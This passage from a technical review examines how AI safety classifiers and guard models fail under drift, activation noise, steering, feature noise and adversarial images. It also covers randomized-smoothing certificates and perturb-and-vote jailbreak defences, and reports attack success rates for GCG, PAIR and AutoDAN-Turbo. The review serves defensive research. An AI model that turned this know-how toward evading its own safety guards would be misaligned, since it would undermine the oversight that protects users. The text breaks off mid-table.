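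The finding about confidence is more believable. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of errors under drift were confident, meaning the classifier gave its wrong answer a probability above 80%. Their other figures imply 79%, since 48.3% of all verdicts were wrong (accuracy was 51.7%) and 38.4% were confident errors. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Whatever caused the collapse here, a linear classifier can easily make confident errors. Suppose a toxic comment has a raw score of 2, which logistic regression converts to an 88% probability of being toxic. If drift lowers the score by 4, to −2, the classifier assigns the comment an 88% probability of being harmless. Its confidence depends only on how far the input lies from the boundary, so it can be high even when the embedding no longer resembles the training data.

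An operator who watches average confidence on live traffic could therefore miss a serious failure. Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking the classifier on newly labelled examples, and retraining it, after every model update.

They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless comments harder to tell apart. The silhouette score, a measure of how well two groups separate, was 0.245 for the base model and 0.198 for the tuned one. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned model has 4 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

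*When Safety Geometry Collapses* examines three guard models, Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, as a company might do to adapt a guard to its own field. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all of its outputs became ambiguous. The researchers trace the failure to the guards' activations, where fine-tuning destroyed the separation between harmful and harmless inputs.

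Here the training changed the guard itself, whereas Sahoo and colleagues changed only the classifier's inputs. The failures also look different to an operator. A guard that never gives a clear verdict is easy to notice, unless the surrounding software treats an unclear verdict as permission to proceed.

### Noise in the activations

Shahani and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of open-weight language models and found that harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. The guardrails they tested were the models' own trained refusals, so the figure doesn't apply to a separate guard model that screens inputs and outputs. The result is still relevant to the idea that refusal works as a classifier embedded in the model, since that classifier would take the noisy activations as its input.

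Noise can stop a model from refusing without making it produce anything harmful. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tested models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, and sorted their answers to safety prompts into refusals, relevant answers without a refusal phrase, fluent but irrelevant text, and broken text. In one of the two designs, the strongest noise removed refusals, but the models wrote broken or irrelevant text instead of harmful answers. Some reasoning models refused more often under noise because they skipped their reasoning and gave a one-line refusal.

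The researchers also read the answers that models gave under weaker noise. In some, the model began to reason about the request but reached no conclusion within the 128-token limit. Others were harmless role-plays that the model had refused without noise, so the noise had corrected a false alarm. A test that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack would overstate the damage in both cases.

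In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random noise with a directed perturbation of the same size. They ran 12 open models on 100 harmful requests and perturbed one layer at a time before each generated token. They chose the directed perturbation using the model's gradients. They used another language model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether the answers were harmful.

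| Model | Random noise, worst layer | Directed change, worst layer | Random noise, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 45% | 74% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 64% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 82% | 96% |

These perturbations are as long as the activation vectors they are added to, although Gu and colleagues call them small. The team rescales each perturbation so that its coordinates have the same mean m and standard deviation s as those of the activation vector h. The squared length of a vector with d coordinates is d(m² + s²), so the two vectors have equal length. If m is close to zero, random noise of this length is almost perpendicular to h, and adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The experiment shows that refusals often fail when a layer's activations are half noise, which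 is much less worrying than failure under a slight disturbance.

The perturbation's size also explains why choosing its direction helped so little. By the √d argument, a worst-case change to a linear score would be 64 times as effective as random noise. Yet the success rate for the tuned Llama model only doubled, and for the base model it fell slightly. Random noise this large already succeeds on 41% of requests, so the success rate can't rise 64-fold without exceeding 100%. Measuring a difference that large would require finding the smallest perturbation of each kind that works. A single gradient calculation may also miss the worst direction by a wide margin, since a refusal depends on many layers and many tokens.

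The any-layer figures look the most alarming because they count a request as successful if noise in even one layer produced a harmful answer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each request gets 28 tries. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, 95% of requests would succeed at least once. The worst-layer figures are more informative but still slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the worst layer using the same 100 requests.

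*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, reports that a model's most vulnerable layer changes after training meant to make the model more robust. A developer who protects only the weakest layer may therefore find a different one exposed afterwards. The team also found that some requests were vulnerable at every layer. The effects of random rewording are similarly uneven, with some requests failing quickly and others almost never failing.

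An attacker who can add noise to a model's activations must be running the model, and can usually also fine-tune away its refusals. For a model behind a chat service, these experiments are mainly useful for finding weaknesses.

Developers sometimes change a model's activations on purpose, however. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector to the activations to strengthen some trait. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It found that steering a model towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious link to harm, gave an attack success rate of 42%. Combining the steering with simple attacks on the prompt gave 80%.

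Developers choose a steering vector for a purpose unrelated to safety, so it is neither random noise nor a worst-case perturbation. If its direction were random with respect to refusal, then by the √d argument its effect would be small unless the vector was very long. An effect this large suggests that the trait's direction overlaps with the one the model uses for refusing.

### Errors in extracted features

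Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built VISTA-Guard, a guard for agents that use outside tools. In their scenario, a malicious tool behaves normally for several calls and does harm only at the end. VISTA-Guard reads a structured summary of three trial calls, including the number of warnings and mismatches, along with features of the agent's proposed next action. A fine-tuned language model then rates the action as high or low risk.

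The team combines the two kinds of error into one score,

score = max(0, 100 − 2·AMR − 1.5·RNR),

where AMR is the percentage of malicious actions the guard accepts and RNR is the percentage of normal actions it rejects. They added noise to the features at test time and measured the score again:

| Noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, all cases | 70.6 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
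| Malicious cases only | 56.6 | 44.1 | 29.1 |
| Normal cases only | 59.1 | 48.7 | 32.7 |

The published table is inconsistent about the guard's score without noise. It gives 67.6, but the loss listed for each entry implies a baseline of 77.8. For example, the table lists the score of 70.6 under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 as a loss of 7.2, although it would be a gain of 3 points over 67.6. The 67.6 matches the main results for the same language model, so the noise test may have used a different run.

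The printed losses for noise of σ = 0.1 are 7.2 points when it affects all cases, 21.2 when it affects only malicious ones, and 18.7 when it affects only normal ones. These figures are not reliable evidence that targeted noise is about three times as damaging as noise on all cases. AMR depends only on malicious cases and RNR only on normal ones, so if the noise were the same, the loss for all cases should roughly equal the sum of the two separate losses, which is about 40 points rather than 7.2.

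The "targeted" noise must therefore have differed in some other way, which Yan and colleagues don't explain. Perhaps it pushed the features towards those of the opposite class, in which case the table compares random changes with directed ones. It's also unclear what σ = 0.1 means for features on different scales, since an error of 0.1 hardly matters in a count of warnings but could matter a good deal in a risk score between 0 and 1.

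A loss of 21.2 points from malicious cases alone means the guard accepts about 11 more malicious actions in every 100, and a loss of 18.7 points from normal cases means it wrongly rejects about 12 more normal actions in every 100. Noise in the features can therefore cause false alarms about as readily as misses.

Yan and colleagues also tested deliberate changes by having a language model rewrite the final actions in 46 malicious episodes to look more innocent. An early version of their guard accepted 2 of the original actions and 8 of the rewritten ones, while ToolShield, a rival system, accepted 5 and 10. MCPMark direct, another system in the comparison, had the largest increase, from 1 to 37.

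In the main benchmark, a later version of VISTA-Guard had the opposite result. It accepted 23.1% of the original malicious actions but only 1.0% of the rewritten ones. The team suggests that rewriting left recognizable traces in the structure of the actions. The rewriting model worked from the task and the earlier tool calls, without feedback from the guards. An adaptive attacker could use such feedback to learn which traces led to rejection.

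### Perturbations that cause false alarms

Perturbing harmless content can make a guard block it, although most robustness tests perturb harmful content and count how much gets through. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on four guards that screen images and text together. In its scenario, someone alters pictures of landscapes or pets and posts them online, and other people use them in ordinary requests, for example to an image-editing service. The guard rejects these requests even though the changes to the pictures are too faint to notice.

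The attacker in this scenario controls the picture but not the text that users send with it. For a harmless picture I, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that

guard(I + δ, T) = unsafe for every text T that users are likely to write,

with no pixel value changing by more than a small limit ε. This is harder than fooling the guard on one known request. Even so, Shi and colleagues report success rates of 78–84% on simulated user requests that the attacker had not seen. They could also steer which rule the guard said the picture had broken, such as the one against violence.

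The attack requires the guard's weights, so it applies most directly to open-weight guards such as Llama Guard 3 Vision. Accidental noise is very unlikely to have the same effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a worst-case change can shift a linear score of those values nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size.

Even a few such pictures could matter to a service with strict limits on false alarms. If one in 1,000 harmless requests contained such a picture and the guard blocked 80% of those requests, the false positive rate would rise by 0.08 percentage points. That increase is negligible for a guard that already flags 5% of harmless requests, but it is larger than the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's newer system flagged.

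Tests that perturb only harmful inputs can't detect false alarms, so a guard that flagged every unusual input would get a perfect score. False alarms can also lead to missed harm. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch off the safety mechanism, and an operator who raises the threshold to stop complaints will let more harmful content through.

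## Randomized smoothing and what its guarantee covers

Random sampling can show how often a classifier errs near an input, but it can't rule out a rare worst-case change. Randomized smoothing can rule out such changes within a certain radius of the input. It replaces the classifier's prediction with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The vote shifts only gradually as the input changes, so the result on one input limits what it can be on nearby inputs. The system uses that limit to compute a certificate, which is a proof that no change shorter than that radius alters the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone.

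### From votes to a radius

Let f(x) be the verdict of an ordinary classifier, "harmful" if s(x) ≥ τ and "harmless" otherwise. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns whichever label f is more likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

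1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the majority label as the candidate.
2. Classify a larger batch of n new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability, with a chance of at most α that the true value is smaller.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

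The candidate label is chosen using a separate batch because the most common label in a batch tends to be overrepresented there.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. A label with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on the label's probability is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
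| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius R only about 2.5 times as long. A few disagreeing copies shorten it noticeably. If 10 of 1,000 disagree, p falls to about 0.976 and R to 0.99. With 100 copies, the system abstains unless at least 66 agree.

An operator who receives a picture from a user doesn't know whether someone has altered it. If g labels the picture harmless with a certified radius of 0.75, it would give the same label to every picture within that distance. The sender therefore can't have got the harmless label by altering a picture that g flags by less than 0.75. Likewise, a certificate on a flagged picture means that an alteration smaller than the certified radius can't have caused a false alarm, as faint changes to landscape pictures did when they made guard models reject harmless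 requests.

### Why the radius holds

Changing the input from x to x + δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and f gives any point in the overlap the same label whichever cloud it came from. The proof calculates how much of the vote the label could lose, given only that its share in the original cloud was at least p.

The most damaging f would place its errors where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, as in the earlier formula for estimating distance from an error rate. The move brings the input closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the label's share of the vote falls to

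Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. Any other f with the same votes at x keeps at least as large a share. The theorem therefore holds for any network, even one whose errors form a thin spike reaching almost to x. A small perturbation into the spike can make f misclassify the input, but the spike takes up too little of the cloud to change the majority.

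R is the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone, because for every change longer than R, some classifier with the same votes at x loses its majority after the change. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier, so g equals f and the ideal radius equals the margin. A developer with a linear activation probe can compute that margin from the score and the weights, without drawing any noisy copies.

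The same formula shows why a single noisy pass has no such guarantee. With p = 0.933 and σ = 0.5, one pass can miss a flagged input 6.7% of the time, and 23% of the time after a change half as long as the certified radius. A majority vote over many noisy passes still flags the changed input, because the label's share of the votes remains well above one half.

### What has to be true for the certificate to help

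A certificate protects a safety classifier only if the radius measures the kind of change an attacker makes, f classifies noisy inputs accurately, the system draws enough noisy copies of the input, and the majority label for the original input is correct.

The Gaussian certificate covers changes whose straight-line length is less than a radius R. Cohen and colleagues note that, for images, a change of length 1 can alter one pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Many attacks instead limit how far each value may move but let all of them move at once. If each of d values moves by r, the total length is r√d, so the guaranteed limit per value is only R/√d, as *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) explains. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1.23 covers a change of less than one of the 255 brightness steps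 in each value. The paper also cites earlier proofs that a large family of noise distributions can't avoid this loss.

Rotating or cropping a picture leaves its content recognizable but changes nearly every pixel, which usually puts the new version far outside the certified radius. For a probe on activations, the guarantee covers only shifts of the activation vector within the radius, and changing one letter of the prompt may cause a larger shift. A system can't add Gaussian noise to the text of a prompt, so smoothing prompts requires random edits and a different certificate.

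*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows how easily the two kinds of distance are confused in a security setting. The attacker could change each numerical feature by up to 0.05 or 0.15, while the certificates covered only changes whose total Euclidean length was within that same number. If 25 features each change by 0.15, the total length is 0.75, five times the certified limit. The smoothed classifier resisted these attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than the certificates guaranteed. Because the limits differ, the paper treats this comparison as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificates cover those attacks.

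**Accuracy on noisy inputs.** The added noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 colour image typically has a length (L2 norm) of about 194, compared with a certified radius of around 1 or 2. If a network is trained only on clean images, its training data contains nothing like these noisy copies.

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After smoothing, an ordinary network classified about 10% of the test pictures correctly, while a network trained with noise of σ = 0.5 classified 62% correctly. Giving every picture the same label would also score 10%. A moderation classifier that responds to noise in this way could label every noisy copy harmless. The vote would then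 be unanimous and the certified radius as large as the number of copies allows, but the smoothed classifier would miss every harmful input.

Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, object that this removes much of the method's appeal, because a developer can no longer apply it to a finished classifier. A developer can instead use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures can still differ considerably from the originals, because the diffusion model estimates the noise incorrectly. They improved the results by training the classifier on the most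 damaging of these errors. In moderation, such an error could make a blurred weapon look like a harmless object before the picture reaches the classifier.

Certifying an input typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the classifier, each on a different noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute needed to certify 50,000 of them at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Returning a label without a certified radius is much faster, and took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A service could certify a test set in advance and classify live inputs by a vote over fewer copies, but the live inputs would then have no certificates of their own.

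The system also abstains more often when it votes over fewer noisy copies. On unaltered ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A classifier with only two labels may abstain less, but the operator still has to decide how to handle abstentions. Blocking every such input could easily exceed a false positive limit of 0.1%. Letting them through makes attacks easier, because Cohen and colleagues warn that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can force the system to abstain most of the time.

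The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. If a service certifies a million inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of radii that are too large could be as high as 1,000.

Several researchers have tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. Lin and colleagues run the network once and estimate the votes by treating most of it as linear near the input. This approximation works best for small noise, but the noise used in smoothing is large, and sampling from the approximation doesn't show how far it is from the real network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that take less computation and have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs. These may suit ordinary traffic, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the certificate is wrong. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*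 (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviewed earlier improvements to smoothing and found that most add computation.

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. This matters most for semantic attacks. If a guard misses a dangerous request worded as routine business, the attacker doesn't need to perturb the request, and smoothing the guard could make the miss more stable. The operator can't detect the error from the certified radius, because correctly and wrongly labelled inputs can have equally large certified radii.

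### Larger noise and lower accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, so adding more noise can certify larger changes. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the radius can be at most about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. At σ = 0.25 that limit is 0.95, so a developer who needs a radius of 1 has to use more noise.

But noise also hides details that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level, and accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. With more noise, fewer pictures can be certified at small radii, because f less often gives the same label to different noisy copies of a picture. For a moderation classifier, accuracy is likely to fall most when the harmful part of a picture is small or faint.

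Accuracy can fall even when the votes become more consistent. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), taking five votes instead of one to classify a noisy picture lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified. The paper attributes the gain to easy pictures, on which extra votes strengthen a majority that was already correct.

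Choosing a different σ for each input, with strong noise for clear pictures and weak noise for subtle ones, can invalidate the guarantee. The proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, so it no longer holds if an attacker's change also alters the chosen σ. Lyu and colleagues report that some published methods have this flaw. Their own method divides the noise between two steps. The first finds the important parts of the picture, the second classifies them, and the proof covers both. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

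A safety classifier can also increase the radius for flagged inputs without changing σ if it accepts more false alarms. To do this, it flags an input when at least a fraction q of the noisy copies look harmful, instead of requiring a majority. By the same proof, a flagged input's radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.933 and q = 10%, the radius grows from 0.75 to 1.39. But the radius of a harmless input with 93.3% of its noisy copies classified as harmless shrinks from 0.75 to 0.11, so an attacker can cause false alarms much more easily. Ordinary false alarms also increase, because a harmless input is now flagged when only a tenth of its noisy copies look harmful.

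### Settings that certify well and settings that stop attacks

A large certified radius requires large noise and many noisy copies of the input. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, found that neither helped much against practical attacks. They attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that use only the final label, on 200 images with up to 2,000 queries per image, and measured the size of the successful perturbations.

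Adding noise of σ = 0.05 lowered accuracy by 3%. Noise of σ = 0.15 lowered it by 12% but hardly made the attacks harder. A network retrained on noisy images had a similar 12% loss at σ = 0.25 and larger certified radii, but it was no harder to attack than the ordinary network smoothed at σ = 0.15. Against one of the three attacks, it did worse than the ordinary network without smoothing.

Using fewer copies made the classifiers harder to attack, although it shortens the certified radius. All three attacks use a binary search to find the boundary. They take a line between two pictures with different labels, query the midpoint, and keep the half whose ends still have different labels. With fewer copies, a picture near the boundary is more likely to get different labels on repeated queries, which can send the search the wrong way.

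This advantage depends on the attacks' search method. Drawing fewer copies doesn't move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier, and an attacker could repeat each query and average the outputs. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attacks that ignore the defence's randomness, but much weaker evidence about attacks that adapt to it.

The successful changes were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but shorter changes might also succeed. The certificate gives a minimum distance to the ideal classifier's nearest error, and a successful attack gives a maximum. An attacker with the network's weights could probably find shorter changes that work.

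Maho and colleagues also note that the certificate describes the ideal classifier, which takes the exact majority vote over all possible noise. A real system uses only a sample of the noise, so its label for an input near the boundary can change from run to run. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the system misclassifies the altered picture in at least a chosen share of runs.

Certified radius is also a poor guide to which classifier best resists known attacks. Nandy and colleagues report that smoothed networks are considerably less resistant to these attacks than adversarially trained networks, even though adversarial training provides no certificate for large models.

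### Certified accuracy on images in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare methods by their certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to recognize noisy pictures directly, so that it doesn't need a separate model to clean them. Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the separate model and trained the classifier to cope with its mistakes. Both certify considerably more ImageNet pictures than the 2019 method:

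| Method | Pictures tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64% | 51% | 33% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The two newer results are hard to rank. The 74% comes from only 100 pictures, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The set-ups also differ. For an earlier method that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 54% at radius 1, while Lei and colleagues, who ran it with a different classifier, report 41%.

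Certification has also become faster. Lei and colleagues certified an image in 1 minute 41 seconds with their largest network. A diffusion method they compared it with took 52 minutes, although it used a tenth as many noisy copies. A faster version of their network took 6 seconds and still certified 45% of images at radius 1.

These figures don't carry over to moderation, where the classifier has two labels and one is much rarer. If 1% of uploads are harmful, a classifier that labels everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 99% at any radius the number of copies allows. A more useful measure would be the share of harmful pictures that the system flags and certifies at a fixed false positive rate. ImageNet tests can't provide this measure because their categories are ordinary objects.

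Some networks can be certified without noise. Their designers limit how fast the score can change, so that changing the input by δ moves the score by at most L‖δ‖ for a known constant L. With two labels and a boundary at zero, the certified radius is the absolute score divided by L. The calculation takes one pass through the network and has no failure probability. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind.

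Brau and colleagues explain that this approach is harder to apply to language models because standard attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change. Researchers have designed replacements that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with certified radii comparable to those of image networks. These certificates are therefore closer to being usable for image moderation than for guard models built from language models.

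## Perturb-and-vote filters for language models

Developers have adapted randomized smoothing to prompts by replacing Gaussian noise with random edits, deletions or rewrites. These systems make several altered copies of a prompt, run a language model or a safety filter on each, and combine the results. Most smooth the language model's own refusals, but developers can apply the same procedure to a guard model.

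Perturb-and-vote filters for language models have weaker guarantees than those for images. The Gaussian certificate for images covers every change smaller than the certified radius, however the attacker found it. Many text certificates hold only if the attack has a certain property, such as failing once a few characters change. An operator can't check an incoming prompt for that property without already knowing which part is the attack.

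### Five ways to alter a prompt

Some automated attacks append a string of odd characters to a harmful request. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to choose the string. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile, and that randomly changing 10% of their characters could cut the attack success rate to below 1%. Their defence, SmoothLLM, has three steps:

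1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fraction q of the characters in each, at random positions.
2. Generate an answer to each copy and use a judge to decide which answers are harmful.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of them. Otherwise return one of the harmless answers.

The final vote makes more sense when the judge is crude, such as a search for stock phrases, and unreliable on a single answer. A system that reliably recognizes harmful answers could simply withhold them.

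SmoothLLM's certificate assumes the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it works as written but fails whenever k or more of its characters change. The random edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, so the system doesn't need to know where the string is, but they have to change at least k of the string's characters to guarantee that the attack fails.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which uses deletion without a vote. The method deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the request alone, the system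 also flags it with any suffix of up to d tokens.

This certificate holds even if the attack isn't fragile, but it assumes that the attacker only adds tokens, that the added tokens are in positions the system checks, and that the filter recognizes the original request as harmful. The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no added tokens. On AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, the rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier fine-tuned for the task.

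Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt while trying to keep its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses operations such as paraphrasing, summarizing, translating and correcting spelling, then takes a vote over the answers. A small trained network chooses the operation for each prompt. The method offers no provable guarantee of robustness. It works if a rewrite keeps the request but removes whatever made the model comply with it.

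*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes a related method, self-denoised smoothing. It randomly hides some of the prompt's tokens, asks the same language model to fill the gaps, and votes over the reconstructed copies. This assumes that the model will restore the request but not the attack. The method has certificates against word replacements for classifying review sentiment and news topics, but none for jailbreaks.

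*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds the noise after the model has converted each token into an embedding vector. Its method, RESTA, runs ten noisy copies of the prompt in parallel. At each step, the model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all of them. After 20 tokens the noise stops, and the model continues from the clean prompt and the opening it has written. RESTA therefore relies on the opening to determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal. It needs no judge, but it needs access to the model's embeddings, which commercial services rarely give to outside developers.

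Hase and colleagues compared noise in every coordinate with noise that only lengthens or shortens each embedding vector. On Vicuna-13B, an older open model, the first kind reduced GCG's success from near its undefended level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. The second kind needed σ between 0.2 and 1.2 for a similar effect. Most of this gap comes from the number of coordinates. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120, so the first kind of noise has a length of about 2.9 when σ = 0.04, while the second kind acts along a single direction and has a typical length of about σ. The two kinds disrupt this attack to a similar degree when compared by the length of the noise.

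### How voting changes the odds

Let α be the probability that one altered copy of an attack prompt leads to a safe verdict. SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe, so the probability that the system gives a safe answer is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, five safe votes are enough.

| Chance of a safe verdict per copy | Safe result, 10 copies | Safe result, 100 copies |
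|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 30% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is the safe one. A vote among ten copies raises the chance of a safe verdict to 95% if each copy has a 70% chance, but lowers it to 15% if each has a 30% chance. In the second case, the system does worse than a single pass, and adding more copies weakens the defence further.

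The k-unstable premise determines α, and a modest increase in k can make the defence fail most of the time. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of the changes land in the string. If 8 changes to the string are enough to stop the attack, it fails in about 86% of copies, and the vote gives a safe result 99.9% of the time. If 12 are needed, the attack fails in about 25% of copies, and the vote gives a safe result only 8% of the time.

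The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A test set in which 70% of altered copies lead to safe verdicts may contain no prompt with α = 0.7. For example, if 70% of the attacks always fail and 30% always succeed, the attack success rate stays at 30% after voting.

### False alarms and cost in erase-and-check

Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version to block a prompt. This makes misses rarer, but it gives every harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. With d = 20, the filter reads 21 versions. If it wrongly flagged each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it would block

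1 − 0.99²¹ = 19%

of harmless prompts. A majority vote would reduce these false alarms but would also destroy the certificate, which guarantees only that one of the versions is the plain request.

Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring versions differ by one token and the filter usually gives them the same label. Kumar and colleagues measured false alarm rates of about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT at this erase length. They had trained the DistilBERT filter on shortened harmless prompts so it would learn to accept fragments. Even these rates are far above the limits of 0.1% or less that some live systems use.

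The rates may also be much higher on other prompts. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, ran erase-and-check on ordinary instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing only in lower case, and Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 19.3%. Erase-and-check passes unflagged prompts to the model unchanged, so the lost answers presumably come from false alarms. If it blocked easy and hard instructions equally often, it blocked about half of them for Vicuna-7B and about a quarter for GPT-3.5.

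The number of filter passes needed depends on where the attack tokens may be. For a 40-token input and d = 20, checking for a suffix takes 21 passes, and checking for one continuous block inserted anywhere takes 611. If the 20 tokens may be scattered through the prompt, the filter must check about 600 billion versions. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that give no certificate. One checked a random 30% of the shortened versions and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. A random 30% would usually leave out the version containing only the plain request, so the filter must often have flagged versions that still contained part of the attack string.

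The certificate covers misses but not false alarms. Kumar and colleagues argue that a user has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. But users often paste in text that someone else wrote, and a third party could alter that text to get it blocked, as Shi and colleagues showed with images. Erase-and-check would be especially vulnerable because it flags the whole prompt if any one fragment is flagged.

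### Results on strings and fluent prompts

These methods work best against the attacks they were designed to stop. Lin, Niu and colleagues compared several of them on Vicuna-7B, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. PAIR is an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request as fluent text until another answers it, and AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. For comparison, the table includes a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary instructions.

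| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
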